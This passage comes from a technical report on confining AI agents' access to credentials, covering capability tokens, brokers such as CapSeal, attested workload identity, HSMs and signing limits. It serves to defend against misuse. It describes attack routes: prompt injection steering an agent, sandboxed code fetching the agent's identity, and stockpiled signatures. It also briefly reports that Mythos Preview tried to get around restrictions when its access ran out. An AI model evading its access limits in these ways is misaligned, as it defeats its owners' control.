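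This depends on the agent never seeing the earlier signatures. If the harness narrows the token inside the sandbox and leaves s₀ in a file there, the agent can use the full token. The harness therefore has to narrow the token somewhere the agent can't read.

Macaroons are fast enough to be practical. In a Python prototype on hardware of that time, adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds and verifying a macaroon took about 96. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that a particular user is still logged in. In an agent system, that service could ask a person to approve a push.

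Macaroons have been harder to adopt. Madden (2024) points out that they have no formal standard and that few people like the library most often treated as the standard. A service that accepts only ordinary API keys can't process a macaroon, so a broker would have to check the macaroon and replace it with the key.

### Biscuit and public keys

A service needs the root key to verify a macaroon, and anyone with the root key can create a macaroon with any permissions. That is fine if one service both issues and checks the tokens. *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), from the hosting company Clever Cloud, explains why this didn't suit requests that pass through many services. Each service would need a copy of the key, and an intruder who broke into any of them could forge tokens for all of them.

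Clever Cloud developed Biscuit to avoid this. The issuer uses a private key to sign the token's first block, which contains the basic rights. Any service can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to forge a token. To narrow the token's rights, the holder adds a block of further conditions and signs it with a temporary key pair. Removing or changing an earlier block invalidates the token.

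An example in Biscuit's documentation starts with a 249-byte token that grants rights to three files. The holder adds a check that allows only reading `/a/file1.txt`, which brings the token to 385 bytes. The verifier then accepts a request to read that file but refuses requests to write to it or read a second file, although the original token permitted both.

Biscuit's blocks can contain facts as well as conditions, so a holder might try to add a block that claims a right to another file. According to Biscuit's specification, the verifier's rules ignore facts from added blocks by default. Biscuit's conditions use a small logic language, and macaroons lack one. Birgisson and colleagues leave each service to define what its caveats mean, which Clever Cloud found burdensome.

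Clever Cloud uses Biscuit tokens for a remote administration agent, an ordinary program with no language model. Each copy gets a token that lets it listen only on its own message channel. Each message arrives with a short-lived token for replying on one temporary channel, so the program needs no general right to send messages.

### Tokens for agents that delegate

When an agent passes part of its work to another agent, the second agent needs some of the first one's access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), from researchers at Google DeepMind, argues against passing on raw API keys or open MCP sessions. It proposes delegation capability tokens, built on macaroons or Biscuit, that could limit a sub-agent to reading one folder on a Google Drive server. The paper outlines this design but does not implement it.

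*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, with working code in Python and Rust. The protocol uses an ordinary signed token for a single step and a Biscuit token for a chain of delegations. In one example, a person's system authorizes an agent to search and send email for 30 minutes, with a budget of 500 cents. That agent adds a block to the token that limits a research agent to search and 100 cents. The search server verifies the whole chain before it answers. Each agent must also state why it is delegating, which helps auditors, though a hijacked agent can state any reason.

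The budget is weaker than it looks because the verifier doesn't add up what the agent has spent and leaves the agents' runtime to keep the total. *AGENTCAP* (2026) instead sends every call through a gateway that tracks how many calls a token has left and checks which agent is presenting it. A sub-agent's token can't last longer or allow more calls than its parent's. It must also cover the same action and resource, so under this rule an agent with a token for a folder can't give a sub-agent a token for just one file.

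Prakash tested AIP with 600 attacks in six categories, and it rejected all of them. Ordinary signed tokens also stopped four of the six categories. Attacks in the other two broke rules that AIP introduces, which limit the number of delegations and require a statement of purpose. None of the six categories included a thief presenting a stolen token that was still valid, which is the case that matters most for custody.

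### CapSeal

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) combines capabilities with a broker. The agent gets a handle that it can use only through the broker and only in the session that produced it. The agent never receives the secret or a token that outside services accept.

The agent opens a session over a local socket, and the broker identifies the calling process through the operating system. The agent then requests a capability, stating its purpose, the name of the secret and the scope it wants. A policy engine can grant the request, refuse it or require further approval. If it grants the request, the agent receives a handle.

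Each use of the handle includes a sequence number, a random value and a timestamp, so a recorded request won't work a second time. The broker checks these along with the session and the handle's expiry and call quota. It then carries out the action with the real secret and records it in a tamper-evident log.

Each capability permits a specific type of action. An HTTP capability covers particular methods, hosts and paths. In one example, the agent can send only POST requests, and only to a model provider's chat endpoint. The broker also limits the size of the request, rejects any authorization header the agent supplies, and checks that the body has an approved structure. An ordinary proxy that adds a key to every request for an approved host would let the agent make a much wider range of requests.

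For SSH, the broker runs the remote command itself. It limits the host, the user, the form of the command, the number of arguments and the amount of output, and it checks the server's key against one named in the capability. Jin and colleagues chose this over forwarding an ssh-agent socket, which would be harder to restrict. Workflows built on forwarding therefore have to change.

They compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent the secret directly:

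| Measure | Baselines (both) | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leakage | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leakage | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use, HTTP | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate requests completed | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the first row shows a benefit. When prompts tried to extract the API key, it leaked in every trial with the baselines and in none with CapSeal. Scripts ran the trials from fixed prompts, so the baselines' rate of 1.000 is a poor guide to how often a model would reveal a key in ordinary use. CapSeal's result is still expected, because the agent's side never had the key.

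No attack succeeded against CapSeal or the baselines in the SSH leakage test or in either test of unauthorized use. The confidence interval for unauthorized use is 0 to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials for each entry. Since the baselines did as well as CapSeal, these results don't show whether CapSeal's restrictions work. This matters because an ordinary broker would also have kept the API key from leaking. CapSeal adds scopes to a broker, and the evaluation provides no evidence that they stop an attack that would otherwise succeed.

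The restrictions at least add negligible delay compared with the wait for a model's response. Over 500 measured requests, the median time for an HTTP request rose from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds. For SSH, the restrictions added 0.208 milliseconds to a baseline of 7.470. All the servers were local, and the SSH times leave out the initial login.

### A capability token is still a secret

An agent that receives a capability token instead of a credential still holds a secret. Anyone who copies a plain macaroon can use it, and the title of Biscuit's specification describes Biscuit as a bearer token. Defenders of capability tokens have several answers to this objection.

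A stolen capability gives a thief less access than a stolen credential. Someone who copies the token from the macaroon example can read one repository until 14:10, which does much less harm than having the developer's full access. But if that repository contains an unreleased product, a single download is enough to leak it. Anthropic's objection to narrow tokens also applies, as the misuse of OpenAI's package-store login illustrates.

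Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. Prakash recommends lifetimes of under an hour but acknowledges that AIP's tokens don't by themselves prevent reuse before they expire. Something also has to fetch new tokens when the old ones expire. If the agent does this, it needs a longer-lived secret, which the thief will steal instead. A process outside the sandbox, much like a broker, therefore has to renew the tokens.

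The issuer can also bind the token to a key, so that it works only with a signature from that key's owner. Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that requires this, and OAuth also has such sender-constrained tokens. A token copied from a log is then useless by itself. If the private key is in the sandbox, malicious code there can copy both the key and the token. A caveat that restricts the token to the agent's network address stops a thief elsewhere, but not a malicious package in the same sandbox, which has the same address.

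CapSeal's handles protect best against copying. Someone who finds a handle in a public log can't use it, because they can't reach the broker through the agent's session. But every request depends on the broker, and the agent can't pass its handle to another company's agent as it could a Biscuit token. A designer who needs both protection against copying and a way to pass access between agents could keep the Biscuit token in the broker and give the agent a handle for it.

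None of these measures stops misuse by whoever controls the agent during the session. An attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need a copy of the handle, because the agent can make any request the handle allows. According to Prakash, a token can't prevent this kind of misuse.

### Taking a capability back

A token that any service can verify on its own is hard to revoke, because services can accept it without checking whether it has been cancelled. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revoking such tokens extremely hard or even impossible. It suggests lifetimes of about five minutes, so the owner can cut off an agent within that time by refusing the next renewal. An eight-hour overnight job would need 96 tokens, and an outage of the renewal service would soon stop it.

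One way to revoke a capability is to check a record at each request. If a service keeps a separate root key for each macaroon it issues, deleting that key cancels the macaroon and everything derived from it. Biscuit gives every block an identifier, so a service can add a parent token's identifier to a blocklist and reject all the tokens that agents have derived from it. This is useful when an orchestrating agent has passed access to many sub-agents, but Biscuit leaves others to maintain and distribute the list. The first version of AIP has no working revocation system. CapSeal is simpler to manage because every request passes through its broker, which can cancel a handle at once.

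*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) tries to support both offline verification and revocation by making each revocation a signed statement. A service determines which tokens are valid from the statements it has received, so it keeps accepting a revoked token until the revocation reaches it. Kuri designed this for disaster zones and damaged networks, where a slow revocation may be the best available. An agent calling GitHub is online anyway, and an extra lookup is a minor burden compared with the risk of leaving a stolen token active.

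### Writing the scope in advance

Somebody has to decide what a capability permits before the agent starts, often without knowing what the task will require. The agent fixing `website` may find that the bug is in a shared library in another private repository. Its read-only token won't let it push the fix, and ten minutes may not be enough to run the tests. A developer who runs into these limits a few times will be tempted to grant access to everything for a day.

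The agent can request more access while it works. Progent, a system discussed in *Agent libOS*, narrows an agent's permissions automatically but requires approval to widen them. This is the right approach because a mistaken reduction only interrupts the work. But people will often have to give the approvals, and Claude Code's users accept nearly all of its requests. CapSeal lets the agent propose the scope of its own access, so a hijacked agent can ask for broad access and give a plausible reason. The policy engine then has to judge the request, and someone has to write its policy in advance too.

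*Insuring Every Action* (2026) avoids broad scopes by tying each token to one exact action. The model proposes an action, such as a refund, and separate software decides whether to issue a token for it. If relevant records change in the meantime, the token stops working. This approach suits a refund better than a debugging session with hundreds of small commands, each of which would need its own decision.

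A scope can also be only as narrow as the service allows. In 2021, Clever Cloud complained that an application that needed to read one repository through GitHub's OAuth had to request access to all of them. GitHub now offers tokens limited to selected repositories, but other services may not offer such narrow scopes. A rule that checks a request's host, path and structure can allow refunds through a payment service, but it can't determine whether a particular customer deserves one.

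A good scope can become too broad when the service changes. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Its existing macaroons have no caveat restricting operations, because reading was the only one, so they might now permit deletion. The service can prevent this by refusing new operations to old tokens. Something similar happened at Tymshare, where Hardy says the code for writing debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler its license.

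Scopes that are too narrow are also risky. An agent whose capability runs out halfway through a job is in the situation where Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions. The agent may instead use an ordinary token that someone has left in a file it can read.

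## Can a program prove what it is instead of storing a secret?

A broker that fetches its keys from a vault needs another credential to log in to the vault. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) describes a typical chain in which a vault holds a database password, a token unlocks the vault, a build system delivers the token, and the build system logs in with a password. The last credential in such a chain is called "secret zero". If someone has to save it in a file, anyone who can read the file can open the vault.

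SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards for giving identities to running programs. SPIFFE's *Solving the bottom turtle* describes a circular problem in which secrets need access control, access control needs identity, and a program usually proves its identity with a secret.

Attested workload identity lets a program prove what it is through facts the platform already has. A cloud provider knows which virtual machines it started, and an operating system tracks which account each process runs under. A trusted service checks these facts and issues the program a short-lived certificate or token, so the program doesn't need an initial password. The program's owner must still trust the cloud provider, the kernel and whoever writes the rules that turn those facts into identities.

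### One identity from boot to expiry

A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://example.org/github-broker`. The first part names the trust domain, a group of systems under one authority. SPIRE, a program that implements the standards, has a central server that signs certificates and a helper on every machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it has no language model.)

Suppose a company runs a broker on a virtual server in Amazon's cloud. Following the sequence in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the broker would get its identity like this:

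1. *Registration.* An administrator tells the SPIRE server that the identity `github-broker` belongs to a process with user ID 1050, running from a particular file on a particular group of machines.
2. *Machine attestation.* The virtual server boots, and the helper gets a document from Amazon that identifies the machine. The SPIRE server checks the document with Amazon, looks up further details about the machine and issues the helper its own certificate.
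3. *Preparation.* The helper logs in with that certificate and receives only the rules for its machine. It obtains a signed certificate for each identity in those rules and keeps them ready.
4. *The request.* The broker starts and asks for its identity through a local socket, without presenting any credential.
5. *Process attestation.* The kernel tells the helper which process is calling. The helper looks up the process's user ID and program file, or asks the container system which service account it runs under.
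6. *Issue.* If these facts match the registration, the helper gives the broker its certificate and private key.
7. *Renewal and expiry.* The broker gets a new certificate before the old one expires. When the broker shuts down, renewal stops and the last certificate soon becomes useless.

Certificates last an hour by default, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts both projects. A thief who copies the private key can impersonate the broker until the certificate expires. Deleting the registration has a similar delay, because services that check only the certificate will accept it until then. An intruder who takes over the helper gets every identity registered for that machine.

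Before the first boot, an administrator gives the helper the server's public certificate so that it can verify the server's identity. The certificate isn't secret, but an attacker who replaced it could direct the helper to a false server. Where no platform can confirm a machine's identity, SPIRE can use a join token. The token is an initial secret, but it expires as soon as the helper uses it. A key in a hardware security device can also identify the machine.

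A program can ask SPIRE for a signed token instead of a certificate. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) shows a sample SPIRE token that is valid for five minutes and one from Kubernetes, a system for running containers, that is valid for a year. An owner therefore can't assume that a token is short-lived just because a platform issued it.

### Exchanging an identity for a cloud token

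An outside cloud won't accept the broker's identity until an administrator there chooses to trust the company's SPIRE server. Federation sets up this trust, often through OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The company publishes its public keys at a web address so the cloud can verify its tokens. The administrator registers the server as a token issuer and decides which permissions each identity can receive. The broker then presents a signed token, and the cloud checks it and returns a temporary credential.

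Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend a separate token for each destination. A token meant for the outside cloud's login service should name only that service as its audience, or intended recipient. If the company's database also accepted that token, anyone who obtained it from the login service could use it to access the database.

Build systems often use federation to upload finished software. The platform gives each job a token that describes it, including its source branch, so a cloud can refuse a deployment credential to a job from an unreviewed branch. But malware inside an approved job can also exchange the job's token for a credential, as the npm malware Mini Shai-Hulud did. The identity tokens it used were real and correctly described the job it was running in.

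Federation also works only if the service supports it. If a service accepts only a fixed API key, the owner still has to store that key. Attestation can control who may fetch the key from the vault. This removes secret zero, but the broker still has to guard a long-lived key.

### Naming the user and the agent in one token

A service often needs to know which user a request is for and which program sent it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way to trade one token for another that carries this information. The requester sends the authorization server a token for the user and, optionally, one for the program that will act. It can also name the target service and the permissions it wants. The server checks the request against its policy and returns a new token, which lasts 60 seconds in the standard's main example.

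The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the service sees only the user and can't tell that a program is acting. With delegation, the token names both. If Alice's coding agent needs to read a repository, the main part of the token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.org/coding-agent" },
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
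  "scope": "repository:read"
}
```

The field `sub` (subject) identifies Alice and `act` (actor) identifies the agent. The service could let Alice delete a repository but refuse the same request from an agent acting for her, and its log would show which of them made the request. The log couldn't show whether Alice wanted it, because if text on a web page leads the agent to read a file, the request still identifies Alice as the subject.

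When an agent hands work to another agent, the token can record the earlier actors, nested inside the entry for the current one. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore those earlier actors when deciding on access. Tallam proposes limiting an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain, so the authorization server would have to apply that limit before it issues the token.

The exchange has some traps for whoever configures it:

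- *Combined permissions.* A request for two permissions at two services asks for both permissions at both services. An agent that needs to read from one and write to the other should make two requests.
- *Revocation.* The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Alice's original token may leave the agent's token working.
- *Anonymous requests.* If the server doesn't authenticate the program asking for an exchange, a thief with one stolen token can trade it for others.

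Developers also have no agreed place to put the agent's name. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) puts it in `client_id`, which identifies the OAuth client, the software that requested the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness) reserves that field for the client's registration and puts the acting agent in `act`. The second approach is clearer when one registered product runs many agents, but it helps only services that can process `act`.

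### Tokens tied to a private key

A short-lived token is still a bearer token unless it is sender-constrained. Programs have two common ways to prove that they hold the private key a sender-constrained token requires.

With mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the program's certificate in the token. The service then accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate, which only a holder of the private key can make.

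DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) puts the proof in the request. The program signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature against the key named in the token. A copied proof fails at a different address, and a service that remembers recent identifiers can reject a proof reused at the same address.

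Mutual TLS works poorly through proxies. Kasselman and colleagues point out that a proxy or gateway may end one encrypted connection and start another, so the service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the program's. Brokers that decrypt an agent's traffic do this. That is fine if the broker holds the token, because the service should then be checking the broker's certificate. If the agent holds the token, a proof inside the request is more likely to reach the service than the agent's certificate is.

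Neither method helps if the agent's code can read the private key. SPIFFE has this problem because its local interface gives a program its private key along with its certificate. An attested agent therefore holds a secret as soon as it receives its identity, even though nobody stored one for it.

The key could instead stay in a separate process that signs on request. The agent's code can't copy the key, but it can misuse the signing process while it has access, as with ssh-agent. With DPoP, an attacker could have the agent request proofs in advance and send them elsewhere along with the token. A service can prevent stockpiling by requiring each proof to include a fresh value it supplies. The attacker would then need continued access to the signing process. A broker that signs only approved requests could also refuse the attacker's requests.

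### Code that matches the same identity

SPIRE's process check identifies the process, but it doesn't cover a language model's goals or the text the model has just processed. Suppose a coding agent obtains a certificate and then opens a README file that contains a prompt injection. The program file, user ID and machine are unchanged, so the agent can still renew its certificate. A stricter rule could include a fingerprint of the program file, which would detect a modified harness but not malicious text in the model's context.

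Kasselman and colleagues list other signals that could affect whether an agent gets a credential, including its configuration, the origin of its software and evidence from hardware. These signals help against tampering and careless deployment, but an agent manipulated by prompt injection may still pass all of these checks.

Code that the agent starts creates a more immediate problem. Suppose the registration identifies the coding agent only by user ID 1042. The harness starts a test script under that account, and the script connects to SPIRE's socket. The helper checks the user ID, finds a match, and gives the script the agent's certificate and key. Starting the script with a clean environment wouldn't prevent this, because the script requests a new copy instead of inheriting one.

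Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that identifying callers by network address lets any process on the machine obtain the identity, and they recommend using process details such as the user ID instead. A user ID separates one account from another but not an agent from its own child processes. A rule can also require the caller to run from a particular program file, which helps if the harness is a dedicated program and the script runs in Python. If the harness is also written in Python, both processes may run from the same interpreter file and match the rule.

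Even a rule that matches only the harness can be bypassed. Code running under the same account may be able to read the certificate from the harness's memory, or start another copy of the harness and have it fetch one. In Kubernetes, a rule based on a service account covers every container in a pod (a group of containers that run together), so putting the sandbox in a separate container of that pod doesn't give it a separate identity.

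The remedy is to run the sandbox under an account with no registration and block its access to the socket and any other route to an identity, such as a cloud metadata endpoint. Giving each task its own identity would also limit the damage, since code in one task couldn't claim another's permissions. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) allows an identity to name either a whole service or one running copy of it. If fifty copies of an agent share a name, the log can't show which one deleted a file.

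### Attesting the agent or the broker

Whether attestation removes custody depends on which process receives the identity.

| Process that receives the identity | Can code run by the model obtain the credential? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agent, with harness and sandbox together | Yes, by asking the socket or reading it from the harness | No stored secret, but the agent has custody |
| The harness, with the sandbox isolated | Not from the sandbox, though the harness's built-in tools may reach it | Custody depends on those tools |
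| A separate broker | No, if the broker is isolated | The agent can use the credential but not read it |

Attesting the whole agent is still better than leaving a permanent API key in its environment. A stolen credential expires within an hour or so, and the owner doesn't have to replace keys by hand. But an attacker who controls the agent can keep requesting new credentials while it runs, so the short lifetime mainly limits what the attacker can do afterwards.

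Kasselman and colleagues require an agent to have credentials but forbid its language model any access to them. They define an agent as a program that calls a model, so they can treat the two as separate. The separation is easy to maintain in an agent that can only look up the weather through a fixed tool. It fails in a coding agent whose shell commands run under the harness's identity, because the model can write a command that fetches the credential.

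An attested broker proves its own identity, obtains a token and adds it to approved requests, so the model doesn't have to fetch that token. The agent can identify itself to the broker with a separate session token. Attestation also removes the broker's need for a saved password to open its vault or log in to a cloud that supports federation.

Some companies already use a similar arrangement, called a service mesh, for ordinary software. A proxy runs beside each program and authenticates its traffic to other programs. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho explain that the mesh gives the certificate to the proxy, so the program doesn't have to handle it. To protect the certificate from an agent, the proxy also needs its own account and memory that the agent can't inspect. All the programs on a machine can also share one proxy, which then has to distinguish the agent's requests from those of other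 programs.

A broker can also hide which agent made a request. If every request reaches the outside service under the name `github-broker`, the service can't apply different rules to a testing agent and a deployment agent. The broker can fix this by using token exchange to obtain a token that names both the user and the agent, without giving the agent that token. Salowey and colleagues recommend logging both the identity that opened the connection and the identity behind the request, so investigators can tell the broker from the agent it served.

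### Standards and cloud services in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on workload identity called WIMSE. The group had planned to submit several protocol standards by March 2025, according to *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, but the documents were still drafts in April 2026. The July 2026 draft of the architecture by Salowey and colleagues has a "TODO" where it should explain how identities cross from one organization to another.

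IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) moves away from bearer tokens by requiring programs to prove possession of a private key. Salowey and colleagues treat AI agents as programs acting for someone else and require each agent in a chain to explicitly set the next agent's permissions. An agent that acts without a request from anyone in particular must use a separate identity or different permissions, so that services don't mistake its actions for a user's.

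The working group has also adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, whose contributors come from companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, and has replaced it with its own version. The July text mostly combines existing standards. It has a good rule that a human's click in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization until the authorization server has issued a matching grant. This prevents a compromised harness from gaining authorization just by faking the click. The draft doesn't explain how to translate a task written in ordinary language into a list of permissions, which is the hardest part of keeping an agent's access narrow.

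MCP has made smaller changes. Its July 2026 revision requires clients to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response names one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, a client's credentials also stay tied to the server that issued them. This helps prevent a client from sending one organization's credentials to another. The revision doesn't tie access tokens to a private key, so they remain bearer tokens.

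MCP's advice that local servers take credentials from the environment is also hard to reconcile with the IETF work. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho forbid environment variables for workload identity credentials in production when the platform offers another method, because monitoring and debugging tools often record these variables and send them elsewhere. Their rule covers a narrower class of secrets, but the same reason applies to API keys.

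The same MCP revision removes sessions from the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that servers needing to remember earlier calls should issue handles, which clients pass as ordinary tool arguments that the model normally reads and writes. If a server accepted a handle as proof of permission, the handle would become a new bearer secret in the model's context. Servers should therefore check the caller's access token on every call and treat the handle only as a reference.

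In 2025, the large cloud companies began offering identities made for agents. Google's Agent Engine uses SPIFFE identities and ties access tokens to the agent's certificate. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent an account without a password, and a parent object called a blueprint obtains tokens for it. Amazon's AgentCore Identity stores tokens and API keys for outside services in a vault, and the agent's code can exchange its workload identity for the token or key it needs, which the code then holds. To keep credentials from the agent, a customer has to run this exchange in a broker or gateway, where commands written by the model can't reach the token or key.

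## What do hardware security modules and secure enclaves protect?

An attested program doesn't need to start with a stored secret, but it still ends up with a private key in its memory, where other code may be able to copy it. A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that performs operations with a key without releasing it. A program sends the module data and gets back a signature or a decrypted message. This prevents theft of the key, but a program with permission to use the module can still use it to sign the wrong thing, which is the harder problem with AI agents.

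### How a module uses a key without releasing it

An HSM can generate a private key and its matching public key internally and release only the public key. It signs data with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures but not forge them, as with Biscuit tokens. A sender can also encrypt data with the public key, and the recipient then has the module decrypt it.

Companies can buy their own HSMs or rent the same protection from a cloud provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its Key Management Service (KMS) on a shared fleet of them. According to AWS, a module decrypts a customer's key only in its own temporary memory and only for the few milliseconds an operation takes. At other times the key is in ordinary storage, encrypted under another key that never leaves the modules in readable form. AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024) states that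 customers can't reach the modules directly. AWS describes KMS as typically cheaper and easier to run than its dedicated HSMs.

Laptops and phones often include similar protection at no extra cost. A trusted platform module (TPM), a chip or a protected part of the processor, can create keys that work only on that machine. Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor in its phones and Macs, does the same and can require a fingerprint before each use. An unattended agent can't pass that check, but without it, any program that the operating system allows to use the key can get signatures.

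These guarantees cover only the copy inside the hardware. A customer can import an existing key into KMS, but AWS leaves the customer responsible for the original. If the key was previously stored in a settings file, someone may already have copied it, so generating a new one in the module is safer.

Badly designed commands can also undo the protection. Owners need to back up keys or move them between modules, so many HSMs can export a key in encrypted form, which is called wrapping. In the early 2000s, researchers found that some modules let the same key both wrap other keys and decrypt ordinary data. Each command was legitimate by itself, but a program with permission to use both could export a protected key and then have the module decrypt it as ordinary data. Owners can prevent this by giving each key only one job and by withholding the wrapping command from programs that only need signatures.

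KMS has no command that exports a signing key, but some of its commands create other keys, called data keys, and return them to the caller. An agent that can use those commands holds any data keys they return.

### One signing request

Suppose a coding agent builds a software package, and a broker gets it signed so that customers can check where it came from. The private key is in KMS. AWS's *sign*, the reference page for the command, describes what the two sides exchange:

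1. *Request.* The broker sends the key's identifier, the signing algorithm, and either a message of up to 4,096 bytes or a digest (a short fingerprint computed from a longer message). The package is too large to send, so the broker sends a digest.
2. *Authentication.* The broker signs the request with its own AWS credentials, which tell KMS who is calling.
3. *Policy.* KMS checks that the caller has permission to sign with this key and meets any further conditions.
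4. *Result.* A module computes the signature, and KMS returns it with the key's identifier and the name of the algorithm.

The broker's AWS credentials are now the secret an attacker would want to steal. Workload attestation can supply them without a stored password, but if the agent can read them, a thief can use them on another machine to request signatures until the credentials expire.

The signing conditions AWS lists for KMS include the caller's account, the key's alias, the algorithm, and whether the caller sent a message or a digest, but none concerns the message's contents. KMS couldn't detect a malicious package from its digest anyway, because the digest looks no different from a safe package's. KMS can therefore ensure that only the broker signs releases, but the broker or a person has to decide whether a release should be signed.

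### Private keys and API keys

Hardware can protect a secret throughout its use only if the service accepts a proof computed from the secret. SSH, code signing, certificate logins and blockchains all work this way. An ordinary API key doesn't, because the service expects to receive the key itself. An HSM can keep an API key encrypted in storage, but a program needs the decrypted key to make a request. Jin and colleagues consider a secret most exposed while it is being used. So hardware can support a broker for API keys but can't replace it.

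A module can protect a shared secret as well as a private key. KMS can compute an HMAC, the function that macaroons use, inside a module, so the shared secret could stay in hardware when a service requires an HMAC of each request.

Many logins exchange a signature for a bearer token. An app registered with GitHub signs a short statement with its private key, and GitHub returns an access token that lasts an hour. An HSM can protect the private key, but the program that receives the token still holds it. If the service supported sender-constrained tokens, the token could be tied to a key in the hardware and would be unusable without that key.

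### The signing-oracle problem

An agent with unrestricted access to an HSM can't copy the signing key, but it can have anything signed. Cryptographers call a system that signs any input with a secret key a "signing oracle". A service that checks the signature can't determine whether the key's owner would have approved.

The standard limits on a cloud account do little about this. AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default of 1,000 operations a second for elliptic-curve keys, which most cryptocurrencies use. That allows 3.6 million signatures an hour.

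An attacker can also stockpile signatures, as with DPoP proofs. KMS signatures carry no timestamp, so AWS suggests putting one in the message and limiting how long each signature stays valid.

In March 2026, attackers turned a key at Resolv, a cryptocurrency company, into a signing oracle. The case didn't involve an AI agent, but an agent with the same access could have done the same damage. Resolv issued USR, a token intended to be worth one dollar, and used the key, held in its cloud account, to approve new tokens. According to Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, an anonymous article that draws on the company's post-mortem, the attackers obtained a contractor's GitHub credential and used it to extract credentials for Resolv's cloud account. After several failed attempts to gain signing rights, they found a role that could edit the key's access policy and used it to give themselves permission to sign.

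The attacker deposited about $100,000 twice, had 80 million USR tokens created in return, and took roughly $25 million. The smart contract (a program on the blockchain) that created the tokens checked the signature but set no limit on the amount. CertiK, a blockchain security company, traces the theft to AWS's key service and says the attacker gained access to a private key. The steps Resolv describes required only permission to use the key, so the key probably never left the hardware.

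A cap in the contract would have limited the loss even with a valid signature. Resolv could also have withheld permission to edit the key's policy from the roles that ran its daily operations. Stopping the theft took about three hours, largely because several people had to approve the pause. Requiring several approvals makes sense for creating money, but one person should be able to order a pause.

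### A stolen key compared with a limited session

The figures in this comparison are illustrative. An agent pays suppliers from a wallet that holds $1,000,000. The signer uses an HSM and allows payments of up to $200, at most 10 payments an hour, in a session of 8 hours. An attacker who controls the agent for the whole session can take at most

$200 × 10 × 8 = $16,000

| What the attacker has | Largest possible loss |
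|---|---|
| A copy of the key | $1,000,000 |
| One minute's use of an HSM with no limits | $1,000,000 |
| The limited signer for a full session | $16,000 |
| The limited signer, until the owner notices after 2 hours | $4,000 |
| The limited signer, with an added daily total of $1,000 | $1,000 |

If an HSM enforces no limits, an attacker with access to it can empty the wallet with one signature, just as they could with a stolen key. An HSM would help more with a key that signs software releases. The owner could cut off the attacker's access to the HSM, revoke any bad signatures, and keep using the same key. If the key itself were stolen, the owner would have to replace it and persuade every customer to trust the new one.

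The signer has to count signatures, not completed payments, or an attacker could save up signed payments and send them all later. Someone other than the agent also has to open each session, because otherwise the agent could get around the 8-hour limit by starting a new session whenever the old one ended.

Tight limits also interfere with legitimate payments. A supplier's bill for $350 would need a person's approval, and an agent with 11 bills due in the same hour would have to hold one back. A list of approved recipients may protect better than a low limit because it blocks all payments to the attacker. An attacker could still make the agent overpay a supplier, but would gain nothing without the supplier's help.

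### AI agents with cryptocurrency wallets

Developers give AI agents cryptocurrency wallets so the agents can pay for data, computing time and other services. The private key to a wallet is an unusually dangerous credential because a signature made with it is enough to move the money, and no bank can reverse the payment.

A safer design keeps the key away from the agent and puts a policy engine in front of the signer. The agent proposes a transaction, and the engine decodes it, checks the recipient, the amount and the day's total, and then requests a signature or asks a person. Only the engine has permission to use the signer. This adds the check on content that KMS lacks, but the engine, like any broker, becomes a target for attackers.

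The engine has to be able to interpret the transactions it approves. A payment to a known address is easy to check, but many transactions run smart contracts, and some of these move no money at first. On Ethereum, for example, a wallet's owner can authorize another address to withdraw tokens later. A rule that checks only the amount transferred would allow this. The engine should therefore reject any transaction it can't interpret, which will block some legitimate ones whenever the agent uses a new service.

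Threshold signatures remove the single key. Several machines each hold a share of it, and a set number of them have to cooperate to produce a signature. No machine ever has the whole key. The Schnorr signature scheme shows how this can work with two machines. The private key is x = x₁ + x₂, and each machine holds one of the two parts. For each message, the machines also choose random numbers k₁ and k₂, and from these they compute a shared public value. Hashing that value with the message and the public key gives a number e. Each machine then calculates its part of the signature:

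s₁ = k₁ + e·x₁

s₂ = k₂ + e·x₂

Modulo a large prime number, the sum is (k₁ + k₂) + e·(x₁ + x₂), which is what one machine holding the whole key x would get with the random number k₁ + k₂. The random number in each part hides that part's key share. Practical protocols add steps that stop a dishonest machine from manipulating the random numbers.

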